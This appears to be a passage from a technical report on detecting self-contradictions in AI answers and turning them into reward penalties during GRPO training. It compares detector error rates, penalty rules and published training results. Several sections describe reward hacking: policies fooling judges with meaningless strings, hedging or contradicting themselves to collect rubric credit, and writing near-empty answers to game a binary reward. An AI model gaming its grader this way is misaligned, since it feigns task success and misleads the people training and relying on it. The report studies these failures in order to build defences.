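Suppose 200 out of 10,000 answers contradict themselves. At the rates Tan and colleagues measured for direct prompting with GPT-4o, the check would catch 153 of them and flag about 3,910 consistent answers, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. With self-criticism, it would catch 134 and wrongly flag about 1,410, so about 9% would be correct.

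Lowering the false alarm rate $F$ improves precision far more than raising recall $R$. Even with perfect recall, self-criticism's false alarm rate would limit precision to 12%. With 75% recall, precision is about 60% at a false alarm rate of 1% and about 91% at 0.15%. If only 1% of answers are contradictory, the false alarm rate must be roughly halved to keep the same precision.

Comparing claims in pairs raises the false-alarm rate further, because each pair is another chance for error. A 40-claim answer has 780 pairs, so a detector with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each pair would wrongly flag about 54% of consistent answers of that length. Keeping that figure below 1% would require an error rate of about one pair in 78,000, and no published detector comes near that.

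Real errors are not independent, because every claim appears in 39 of the 780 pairs. If the extractor drops the condition from one claim, that claim may contradict several others. Consistent answers would still average 0.78 false flags each, but the flags would be concentrated in fewer answers. If they came in groups of five, only about 14% of consistent answers would be flagged.

Bunching concentrates the false flags in nuanced answers, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a fifth of the answers are nuanced, and the check falsely flags 0.4% of the claim pairs in those answers but only 0.025% in plain ones. The average over all pairs is still 0.1%. The check would flag about 33% of consistent answers overall, but 96% of the nuanced ones and 18% of the plain ones. A developer who saw only the overall rate would miss that difference, but it would still affect training, because GRPO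 compares nuanced and plain answers to the same prompt.

### Testing with matched pairs

Most test sets contrast contradictory texts with plain ones, so a detector can score well by flagging any text that mentions two rival positions. Matched pairs, like those used to audit the extractor, prevent this because each pair has a contradictory answer and a nuanced answer on the same topic, with the same two positions and nearly the same words.

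1. The developer picks a topic and two positions that exclude each other, such as replacing a boiler now and waiting until spring.
2. A writer produces an answer that flatly recommends both, some paragraphs apart, and a nuanced partner in one of the eight forms. For conditions, the partner recommends replacing the boiler now if it leaks and waiting if it doesn't. For rounding and shared names, the writer starts from two figures or two things with one name.
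3. Two people label each answer as contradictory, consistent or unclear. They don't know what the writer intended or what the check decided.
4. The whole check, including the extractor if there is one, runs several times on every answer.
5. The developer reports two numbers for each form: the share of nuanced answers flagged, and the share of their contradictory partners flagged.

If the check flags 90% of the contradictory answers and 85% of the paired answers that reconcile the same two positions with an "if", it is detecting the two positions but not the condition. With 100 pairs per form, 5 false flags are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. A sample of that size is enough to find the forms with the most false flags, but not to show that the overall rate is as low as 0.15%.

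To estimate the overall false alarm rate, the developer can run the check on several thousand of the policy's own answers and have people read only the flagged ones. If the check flags 60 of 5,000 answers and people reject 45 of those flags, the false alarm rate is about 0.9%. The developer can also average the rates for each form of answer, weighted by how often the policy uses that form. If 30% of answers are conditional with a false alarm rate of 6%, 5% give probabilities with a rate of 20%, and the rest have a rate of 1%, the overall rate is about 3.5%. The developer needs to update these weights during training because the policy may start to write differently.

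People make mistakes in this test too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues started from 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled as consistent. They reviewed errors suggested by a language model and found real ones in 128 of the summaries. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found contradictions in research papers that the human evaluator had missed. Some apparent false alarms are therefore correct, possibly including some of GPT-4o's on ContraDoc. Someone should re-read every flagged answer labelled "consistent" before counting it as a false alarm.

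Some disagreements have no right answer. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes pairs of sentences that contradict each other only if the reader adds a likely but unstated inference. An annotator who makes the inference answers "contradiction", and one who doesn't answers "neutral". Annotators can also disagree when a reference is unclear. Written guidelines can settle some of these cases, for instance by telling annotators to use the user's question as context but assume nothing else that is unstated. The developer should again report how often annotators agreed before they discussed their labels. For comparison, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two people label 150 examples, and they agreed on 88% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. The researchers discarded 181 examples from their dataset because the annotators could not decide.

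The last choice is the threshold at which the grader acts, and it depends on what a false alarm costs in reward. If wrongly penalising a sound answer does $k$ times as much harm as missing a contradiction, the grader should act only when the probability of a real contradiction exceeds

$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

For $k=9$ that is 90%. A rule that zeroes the whole reward has a larger $k$ than one that withholds credit for a single item, so the same check may be good enough for withholding credit but not for zeroing the reward.

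The judge's own confidence score may be a poor basis for this threshold. Semnani and colleagues asked models for a score from 0 to 1, and o3-mini rarely gave anything between 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. The developer could instead use the share of repeated runs that flag an answer, though this takes more compute. Either way, the developer should set the threshold on one half of the labelled answers and measure the error rates on the other half. The matched pairs contain far more contradictions than the policy's output, so the probability that an answer with a given score contains a contradiction has to be estimated from a sample of real answers.

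### What reduces false alarms

Requiring the judge to quote both passages is worth doing, but it stops only one kind of false alarm, in which the judge invents a conflict. This does sometimes happen. GPT-5 Nano reported inconsistencies in sample sizes and result values that were not in the research papers it read. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the errors planted in academic papers when it read one paper at a time, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it made up findings instead of reporting none. The program that checks quotations against the answer would catch many such inventions, and grading one answer per call should prevent some of them.

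But nuanced answers do contain the two passages that the judge quotes, and false alarms usually happen because the judge overlooks the wording around them. The prompt behind GPT-4o's 39.9% and the PatternEval prompt both already required quotations.

A second judge can look for that wording by trying to reconcile the claims, but it can't find a condition in text it hasn't received. Tan and colleagues also tried a second call that received only the flagged sentences, without the document. The false alarm rate fell only from 39.9% to 35.6%, recall fell from 76.3% to 71.2%, and 53% of the verdicts the second call changed went from right to wrong. Self-criticism, which did have the document, removed far more false alarms.

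Xie and colleagues used a more specific prompt, which allowed a report only if the model described a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explained why no response could satisfy both, and showed that nothing in the context resolves the conflict. On the same groups of rules, reports fell from 221 to 13 and valid ones rose from 3 to 5, which raised precision from 1.4% to 38.5%. Eight of the 13 reports were still wrong, and five valid reports are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop in reports is large and there was no sign of lost detections.

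The same demand fits the second reading of an answer:

1. The second judge receives the prompt, the whole answer and the flagged passages.
2. It looks for wording in the answer that lets both claims stand, such as a condition, a speaker, a date, a probability or a correction, and quotes it.
3. If it finds none, it describes a situation in which both claims apply and explains why they can't both be right.
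4. It returns "reconciled", "contradictory" or "unclear".

The quotation in step 2 guards against the opposite error, in which the judge explains away a real contradiction. Almost any two statements can be made compatible by adding a fact. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) makes this a task, asking a model to invent an explanation that reconciles two apparently contradictory statements. That skill is useful for interpreting puzzling evidence, but a grader should not supply what the answer left out. For answer X, a judge might suppose that the buyer should use supplier A for the first order and B for later ones. X never mentions this, so the contradiction stands. For answer Y, the judge can quote the reconciling words "if price decides". The judge should allow some leeway for rounding and shared names, because the answer may rely on ordinary knowledge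 instead of an explicit phrase.

In the local government policies that Sami and colleagues tested, reading clauses in context removed 83% of the false flags and 6% of the correct ones. If a second judge had the same effect on GPT-4o's self-criticism results, a rough calculation puts the false alarm rate at about 2.5%, down from 14.4%, and recall at about 63%, down from 67%. With 2% of answers contradictory, precision would rise from 9% to about 34%. Two out of three flags would still be wrong, so a second reading can't make up for a first judge that flags too freely.

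Better instructions and training can improve the first judge. In addition to the exemptions in the PatternEval prompt, the instructions could include one for self-corrections like that in *AbductionBench* (2026). *AbductionBench* marks a step of reasoning only if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. Later steps that merely add detail are exempt. Wang and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model, PatternRM, on responses that three judges had labelled identically. Training raised its precision on contradictions from 37% to 60% when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

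Models don't always follow exemptions, so it can help to have a program apply them instead. *DocPrism* (2025), a tool that compares code with its documentation, has the model label the type of each mismatch, and a program then discards the harmless types. This produced fewer flags than telling the model to ignore those types, both with Llama 3.1 and with the newer GPT-4.1. In a consistency check, the judge could label each candidate with one of the eight forms or "none of these", and the program would keep only the candidates labeled "none of these". Labeling a real contradiction as one of the eight forms would hide it, so the developer has to check recall on the contradictory partners again.

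Finally, the judge should be able to answer "unclear" without the policy being penalized. Human annotators sometimes can't decide, and a judge that must choose between yes and no will turn some of those cases into penalties. But a judge might not use the option when it should, as Gemini's invented findings suggest. The grader can also treat disagreement as "unclear" and penalize an answer only if several judges or runs agree that it contradicts itself. This lowers recall, and a policy could escape the check by keeping both positions and wording them vaguely enough to leave the judge undecided. The developer should therefore record the share of "unclear" verdicts throughout training and have people read a sample of them whenever it rises.

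## Turning a detected contradiction into a lower reward

When the check flags an answer, the penalty has to be large enough that contradiction no longer increases the reward, but not so large that false alarms severely lower the reward for sound answers. The supplier example is simple enough to calculate that minimum penalty.

### Four rules

Let $r$ be the rubric reward, the share of the rubric's weight that an answer earns. Let $h$ be 1 if the check flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

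A *fixed deduction* takes the same amount $d$ from every flagged answer, but never pushes the reward below zero:

$$r_{\text{deduct}} = \max(0,\; r - d\,h).$$

Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula in which an answer instead earns points for avoiding each bad behaviour on the rubric. With a contradiction item worth −2 in the supplier rubric, an empty answer would earn 2 of 10 points, because it contradicts nothing. This is the same reward as a deduction of 0.25, only rescaled. GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels the rescaling, so both versions produce the same update unless a reward hits the floor of zero. (Every item in their own datasets had a positive weight, so their runs never used this part of the formula.)

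*Item denial* withholds credit only for items whose supporting claim the answer contradicts elsewhere. If $h_j$ is 1 for such an item and 0 for the rest, the reward is

$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j\,(1-h_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A *gate* sets the whole reward to zero:

$$r_{\text{gate}} = (1-h)\,r.$$

Two projects train image-reading models with gates, though neither gate is specifically for contradictions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide items into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. They use this rule because in a plain weighted sum, additional items could make up for a failure on an essential one. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, write "pitfall" items for common mistakes about an image, and a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit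 for the final answer and all the positive items. Both projects report better benchmark scores, but their main comparisons are between whole training methods, so they don't show whether the gates caused the gains.

A *failure clause* works on groups of items. A group earns its weight $W_k$, the sum of its items' weights, only if the answer meets every item in it and the group's failure clause doesn't fire ($h_k = 0$):

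$$r_{\text{clause}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,(1-h_k)\prod_{j \in I_k} c_j}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

In the supplier example, one group worth 6 points could contain the recommendation of B and the two facts that justify it. The other two facts would form a second group worth 2 points. The first group would have a clause that fails it if the answer also recommends another supplier for the same order under the same conditions.

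### What the three answers earn

Answer X recommends A and later B, Y recommends A under one condition and B under another, and Z recommends only A. The table assumes that the deduction is 0.25, the check detects the contradiction in X, and the judge accepts Y's conditional recommendation of B.

| Rule | X | Y | Y after a false alarm | Z | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
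| Fixed deduction | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Item denial | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Failure clause | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the judge doesn't accept Y's recommendation, Y starts with a score of 0.5. A false alarm then doesn't lower its score under item denial, because there is no credit to withhold, but the gate still reduces it to zero.

The failure clause also lowers Z's score, although Z is consistent. Z doesn't recommend B, so its first group fails and Z loses the points for two correct facts. This loss comes from grouping the items and would happen without any consistency check.

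GRPO compares answers within a group, which changes the effect of the penalties. In the earlier group of X and three answers like Z, X had an advantage of +1.73 without a check. A deduction of 0.25 lowers X's reward from 1 to 0.75 but leaves its advantage at +1.73, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and the other three answers are still tied below it. Item denial and the failure clause make all four rewards equal, so the group produces no update. The gate gives X an advantage of −1.73.

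The same division makes false alarms worse. Suppose all eight answers in a group deserve full marks and the check wrongly flags one. That answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or the whole reward. A small penalty therefore has a small effect only in groups whose rewards already differ, and, as described earlier, groups tied at full marks are common. In versions of GRPO that skip the division, such as Dr. GRPO, a smaller penalty still lowers the advantage by less.

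### When contradiction stops paying

Suppose the policy can't reliably predict which supplier the rubric favours. A committed answer recommends only one supplier, and $p$ is the chance that it recommends the right one. As before, $R$ is the check's recall and $F$ is its false alarm rate, which here means the chance that it wrongly flags the recommendation in a committed answer.

Under item denial, a committed answer always earns half the marks for its facts. It earns the other half if it picks the right supplier and the check raises no false alarm. Its average reward is

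$$0.5 + 0.5\,p\,(1-F).$$

A contradictory answer always contains the right recommendation, but it loses those 4 points whenever the check catches it. Its average reward is $1 - 0.5R$. Commitment earns more when

$$R > 1 - p\,(1-F).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $F = 0.1$, recall has to exceed 0.46. If the check raised no false alarms, recall would only have to exceed 0.4, the chance of committing to the wrong supplier.

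The weight of the recommendation doesn't affect this threshold. If the recommendation were worth a share $s$ of the marks, commitment would earn $1 - s + s\,p(1-F)$ and contradiction would earn $1 - sR$, so $s$ cancels when the two are compared. The failure clause therefore has the same threshold, even though it puts 6 of the 8 points at risk, because a committed answer risks those points too.

Under the gate, a committed answer earns its usual average of $0.5 + 0.5p$ unless the check wrongly flags it, and a contradictory answer earns 1 unless the check catches it. Commitment earns more when

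$$R > 1 - (1-F)(0.5 + 0.5p),$$

which is 0.28 with the same numbers. A fixed deduction leaves commitment with $0.5 + 0.5p - dF$ and contradiction with $1 - dR$, so recall has to exceed

$$F + \frac{1-p}{2d}.$$

For a deduction of 0.25 that is 0.9. Below a deduction of about 0.22, not even perfect recall would be enough.

| Chance of picking the right supplier | Item denial or failure clause | Gate | Deduction of 0.25 |
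|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The table gives the recall each rule needs when the false alarm rate is 10%. Questions with more options require higher recall. With three equally likely suppliers, recommending all three still increases the expected reward under the item denial rule unless recall exceeds 0.70.

Some existing detectors meet these thresholds. Tan and colleagues measured a 14.4% false alarm rate and a recall of 0.67 for GPT-4o with self-criticism. At that false alarm rate, item denial needs a recall of 0.49 when $p = 0.6$. Llama 3.2's recall with the same method was 0.27, too low for item denial or the gate. But GPT-4o with direct prompting also meets the threshold, even though it flagged 39.9% of consistent documents, so a check can remove the incentive to contradict and still be too inaccurate to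 train on.

These derivations compare average rewards, whereas GRPO compares each answer with its group. Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence that averages are a good guide. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, with judges that accepted or rejected each answer. They had first fine-tuned the policy so that a small share of its answers were meaningless patterns, such as a lone "{", that fool some judges. Such a pattern gains on average when the judge accepts it more often than the rest of the group. In one run, the judge accepted a pattern 30% of the time and the starting policy's answers 26% of the time. This pattern barely spread, although the researchers had predicted that the policy would exploit it first.

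They also found that exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where an accepted trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group and so received about 2.6 times the advantage. The chance of picking the right supplier is also lowest on hard prompts, so a developer using the thresholds should estimate $p$ on those prompts rather than on the average prompt.

In two runs, the researchers also tested a partial defence, repeating the training with a rule that rejected whichever pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other. A consistency check could fail in the same way. Suppose it catches 90% of contradictions between plain sentences but only 30% of those between a sentence and a table. Its average recall may be well above the 0.46 threshold, but contradictions between a sentence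 and a table still earn 0.85 under item denial, compared with 0.77 for commitment. Recall has to exceed the threshold for every form of contradiction the policy writes.

### What the gate costs sound answers

The gate needs the least recall, but it lowers the reward for sound answers more than item denial does. With the numbers above, committed answers receive an average reward of 0.80 without a check, 0.77 under item denial and 0.72 under the gate. A false alarm reduces the reward for an answer that correctly recommends B to 0.5 under item denial and to 0 under the gate.

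False alarms lower the reward for conditional answers more because the check flags those answers more often. Suppose the check wrongly flags 1% of plain committed answers, and the judge accepts conditional recommendations. Under the gate, answer Y earns less than a guess at one supplier once the check flags more than about 21% of answers like Y. Under item denial, that happens only above about 41%. Between those two rates, the gate trains the policy to drop its conditions and guess, while item denial still gives the conditional answer a higher reward.

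A judge with a low false alarm rate can still err by rewarding hedged answers. If it always credits "A if price decides, B if delivery time decides", the policy can earn full marks without working out which supplier is right. Once answer X is no longer rewarded, the policy could start attaching conditions to everything. The consistency check can't prevent this, because such answers are consistent. The rubric item should therefore require an unconditional recommendation when the prompt gives enough information to decide.

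The policy could also discuss both suppliers and choose neither. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge credits such an answer for recommending B. If we ignore false alarms on these answers, they earn an average of $0.5 + 0.5a$ under item denial, so commitment earns more when $p(1-F) > a$. Yu and colleagues tested a judge on 250 responses written to avoid giving a final answer, many of which mentioned the right answer. The judge wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of its verdicts. At that rate, avoiding a choice would earn about 0.56 in the supplier example, less than the 0.77 for commitment.

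### ProRubric, the nearest tested design

No published experiment compares the four rules on contradictions. The closest work is ProRubric, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduced in September 2026. ProRubric uses groups with failure clauses to counter the drop in answer quality caused by training on a weighted sum.

Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 items on a prompt's checklist into two to five groups. For medical prompts, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding on tests. The model rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause. During training, the judge reads these paragraphs and gives one verdict per group.

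One prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 items, which ProRubric turns into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The 59-point group requires the answer to tell the user to seek urgent in-person evaluation. An answer fails this group if, among other things, it presents the situation as non-urgent.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps. In the table, appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria held out from training, and coverage is the score on the benchmark's ordinary rubrics. Figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

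| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall rating by the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, and also raised coverage. In an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. Both trained models still scored below their untrained versions.

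The failure clauses account for little of this. Removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. A single overall rating with no groups also did as well as ProRubric, so the results mainly support not adding up scores for individual items. The clauses had a clearer effect in the experiment that edited answers before any training. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed the weighted-sum reward, but it lowered the reward by 1.4 points when the items were only grouped and by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

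The researchers prefer failure clauses to deductions because an answer can make up for a deduction with other items. If a contradiction deducts 2 points and the answer is missing two easy items worth 1 point each, adding those items restores its score. The medical checklists average around 30 items, so a policy usually has something left to add. When a failure clause fires, the whole group scores zero regardless of its other items.

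The policy can still earn points from the other groups because ProRubric adds up the groups' weights. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 after training on the weighted sum. Judge models that saw no rubric disagreed about whether this training improved the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

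Merging everything into one group works almost like a gate, since a single failure removes the whole reward. Appropriateness didn't drop, but in about two-thirds of the sampled groups every answer got the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. A gate that fires only on contradictions would cause fewer ties, because most answers are consistent and would keep their ordinary rubric scores.

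Judge errors also add up in large groups if the judge grades items one at a time. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, wrongly refused credit in 3.2% of its medical verdicts. If those errors were independent, an answer that met all eight items in a group would be denied credit for the group at least 23% of the time. ProRubric avoids this by asking for one verdict per group, but then the judge has to check every requirement at once. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns about the opposite mistake of making items so small that confidently wrong answers get partial credit. It recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful. For the supplier question, that could be "recommends B and no other supplier for this order".

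The study didn't test a clause about contradictions. Its instructions for writing groups mention contradictions only to resolve conflicts between rubric items. Some of its clauses might still catch a contradictory answer. For example, an answer that sends the accident victim to hospital but also calls the situation non-urgent should lose the 59-point group. This works only if the clause's writer anticipated the wrong position, and penalty items have the same limitation.

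Another part of the study is closer to a general consistency check. The researchers added one criterion, worded the same on every prompt, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. It raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. Some gain was to be expected, because the criterion covers nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria. But the judge applied it badly, and a second model that reviewed a sample of its rejections of untrained answers found 52% of them unwarranted. A criterion about the whole answer can therefore change training even with a noisy judge. A fixed item such as "does not contradict itself" would be easy to test in the same way.

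### Letting the last answer count

On questions with one correct answer, a grader can avoid the problem by deciding which answer is final. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to compare a model's response with a reference answer. Reasoning models often propose one answer, find a mistake and give another, so the judge is instructed to check whether later answers modify or correct earlier ones and, if so, to compare the final one with the reference. If the final answer is unclear, the judge marks the response incorrect.

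Under the guidelines for labelling the training data, a result that the response calculates replaces an initial guess, and a long response that keeps changing its answer is incorrect. If a response to a multiple-choice question gives the label of one option and the text of another, the text counts. Such a response can be marked correct despite contradicting itself, presumably because a wrong letter is more often a slip than a second answer.

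The rule removes the benefit of recommending both suppliers, as answer X does, without a separate check for contradictions. If the judge treats B as final, X earns credit only when B is right, like an answer that recommends only B. If the judge finds no clear final answer, X earns nothing for its recommendation. X's first paragraph doesn't improve its score in either case. The rule also avoids penalizing honest corrections, which a contradiction detector might flag.

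But it doesn't penalize X's first paragraph either. When B counts as final, X gets the same score as the answer that recommends only B, even though the user still reads advice to choose A. The rule also misses conflicts outside the final answer, such as a delivery time of three days in one paragraph and three weeks in another. A judge that applies the rule strictly would reject answer Y as unclear, even when conditional advice is the best response. A judge that reads the whole text for contradictions can handle all three cases, but how well it does so depends on its recall and false alarm rate.

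The evidence for the xVerify judges comes from short, objective answers. All 14 versions were more than 95% accurate, including on question sets and models absent from their training data. Those figures cover every kind of response, so they don't show how well the judges apply the rule for responses that give several answers. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against the smallest version in six runs, and the policy never exploited it. However, the tricks they were looking for were meaningless strings, and the judge was given only the final boxed answer or the last 1,000 characters, which would often have left out an earlier, conflicting answer.

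A stricter version of the rule seems best for a rubric item that asks for a decision. A later recommendation should replace an earlier one only if the answer says so, as in "Actually, A cannot deliver by Friday, so choose B." Otherwise the two recommendations conflict and the item is unmet. Gunjal and colleagues already tell their rubric-writing model to include an essential item such as "The final answer is (B)" when a question needs a clear conclusion. A judge could reasonably give X no credit for an item worded like that.

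Hiding the right answer from the model that reads the response also helps. Yu and colleagues have a model extract the value a response gives, and a program then compares it with the correct one. In the supplier example, the model would have to report which supplier X recommends without knowing that B earns the points. It should report both, and the program would find no match. When the model could see the correct values, the share of responses without a final answer that wrongly received credit rose from 11.5% to 15.7%.

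### Which side should lose credit

The consistency check can't show which side of a contradiction is wrong. For answer X, the rubric can, since it favours B. But X earned no points for recommending A, so penalizing only that recommendation would leave X with full marks. The grader has to remove the credit for B, even though B is the right choice, because the points are for clearly telling the user to choose B, and X didn't do that.

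Withholding only half the credit, on the grounds that one of the two recommendations is right, gives X 0.75. That is also the average score for committing to a supplier at random, so if the check misses any contradictions, contradicting scores higher on average. With $p = 0.6$ and $F = 0.1$, recall would have to exceed 0.86 for committing to score higher than contradicting, compared with 0.46 when the grader withholds all 4 points.

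Two contradictory claims can each earn credit. An answer might meet one item by saying that a repair is safe to do at home and another by saying that only an electrician should attempt it. The grader should withhold credit for both items. If it withheld credit only for the less valuable one, the policy could contradict its more valuable claim and still keep the credit for it. If the answer clearly withdraws one of the claims, there is no contradiction, and only the claim that still stands should earn credit.

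Conflicts among three or more claims are harder to treat fairly. In the earlier marketing plan, whose two expenses together exceed the budget, changing any one of the three figures could fix the plan. Item denial would withhold any credit the three figures earned, which is harsh if two of them are correct. When the rubric gives the correct budget, the grader could keep the credit for that item and withhold it only for the expenses, since the budget is useful to the user without them. The same reasoning doesn't justify credit for B in answer X, because a recommendation is of little use when the answer also gives its opposite.

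Basic GRPO spreads the effect of lost credit over the whole answer, whichever item loses it. Tian and colleagues apply the credit for each item only to the text up to the end of the sentence that supports it. For X, this would exclude the text after the recommendation of B in paragraph four, but paragraph one would still share the credit because it comes earlier. To discourage the recommendation of A specifically, the grader would have to penalize that passage, using the quotation the judge has already supplied to locate it. If two factual claims conflict and no rubric item settles which is right, the grader would have no basis for choosing between them, so the penalty should cover both.

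## What happened when consistency was rewarded in training

As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to have penalised contradictions inside a factual answer while a rubric supplied the rest of the reward. So nobody has tested on a real policy whether item denial, a gate or any other rule eliminates answers like X. The available evidence comes from experiments that rewarded consistency between an answer and something else, such as a character description, the model's own reasoning or retrieved documents. Consistency rose in all of them, but the effects on the rest of the answer differed.

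### Consistency rose, but other qualities sometimes fell

In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2020), Song, Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot to fit a persona made up of a few sentences such as "My cat's name is Tom". A natural language inference (NLI) model compared each reply with the persona, and the reward rose with the probability of entailment and fell with the probability of contradiction. A second part of the reward came from a classifier trained to distinguish the chatbot's replies from human ones.

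Without a consistency or quality reward, 12.1% of the chatbot's replies contradicted the persona. The NLI consistency reward alone lowered this to 7.2%, but the replies became less fluent, and the share of distinct word pairs fell by more than a third. With both rewards, contradictions fell to 5.6%, and the replies were more fluent and more varied than with neither.

The evaluation counted contradictions with a different NLI model from the one used in training, so the chatbot can't have improved just by learning to score well with the first model. But both models were trained on the same dataset and may share some errors. The task was also easier than checking a long answer, since each reply was short and the persona was fixed.

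More recent work rewards agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used a method called Ground-GRPO to train models to answer questions from supplied documents, and to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. The models sometimes found the answer in their reasoning and then refused anyway. In one response, the model concluded in its reasoning that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in football, but then apologised for finding nothing. The researchers added an NLI score for how well the reasoning supported the decision to answer or refuse.

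In tests of this reward with two models on three datasets, agreement between reasoning and decision rose by 8% on average. The overall trust score, which combines correctness, refusals and citations, fell in five of the six model-dataset combinations, by 1.2% on average. If the reward had no effect, five or more falls out of six would still happen about 11% of the time, so the loss is not firmly established. The gain is uncertain too, because an NLI model also measured the agreement, and some of the improvement may come from wording that NLI models score highly.

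*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) had better results with questions about videos. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest questions from 31.3% to 46.7%, but the reasoning supported the answer in only 57.9% of responses. The paper's method adds a bonus in three steps.

1. It keeps only the responses whose accuracy is at least average for their group.
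2. A slowly updated copy of the policy reads each response's reasoning and estimates how likely the given answer is to follow.
3. Correct responses get the bonus if this likelihood is at or above roughly the group average.

The method also drops the KL penalty, a common part of GRPO that discourages the policy from drifting from the original model. The researchers tested that change separately. They also tried a more direct consistency reward, in which the copy wrote its own answer from the policy's reasoning and the policy received a bonus if that answer was correct.

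| Training method | Reasoning supports the answer | Accuracy on the hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| No KL penalty, no consistency reward | 70.0% | 51.3% |
| No KL penalty, copy writes its own answer | 86.4% | 49.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 82.4% | 53.4% |

Dropping the KL penalty produced about half of GRPO-CARE's gain in consistency and two-thirds of its gain in accuracy. The consistency bonus added another 2.1 points of accuracy. A difference that small could be noise on a set of 1,321 questions, although accuracy also rose on both easier sets. Choosing a training method by consistency alone would have been a mistake, because the most consistent model was less accurate than the one trained with no consistency reward.

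Chen, Ge and colleagues restricted the bonus to correct answers to avoid reinforcing "consistent-but-wrong" reasoning. *MOCC-R1* (2026), which trains a model to write counselling responses, similarly multiplies the quality reward by a consistency factor, because an added bonus could over-reward coherent but poor responses. Item denial and the gate only take points away, so an answer can't earn anything just by being consistent.

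### A zero for any contradiction with the sources

The closest published match to a gate is Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, which Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. For each answer, a program retrieves passages from web pages collected in advance. A 32-billion-parameter model then checks whether the whole answer contradicts the passages anywhere. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" also earns 1, because it contradicts nothing.

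The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect short answers, with "I don't know" allowed | 60.6% | 27.6% |
| Claims per biography | 30.0 | 13.6 |
| Correct claims per biography | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Average score on ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.2 |

The biographies lost more than half their claims, but nearly all the lost claims were incorrect. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time after training. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

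A comparison run used VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims that the documents support. This run also reduced errors, but its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark graded by a judge model, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, the score fell only to 53.9.

These results show that an all-or-nothing reward can reduce errors without damaging other skills, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the stable scores partly reflect that rule. Errors were also very common before training, so most zeros probably went to answers that deserved them. Contradictions within an answer are much rarer, so most of a consistency check's flags could be wrong even with a fairly low false alarm rate. The check used in this training compares claims with documents, so answer X could pass it if no document says which supplier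 to choose.

The KL penalty had the opposite effect here to the one it had in GRPO-CARE. When the penalty was weak, the policy exploited the binary reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The effects probably differ because GRPO-CARE gives no reward for an empty response, while the binary reward gives full marks to an answer with almost no content. A rubric with a consistency penalty falls between the two, because the policy has to include the claims that earn rubric credit but can drop every other claim without losing reward.

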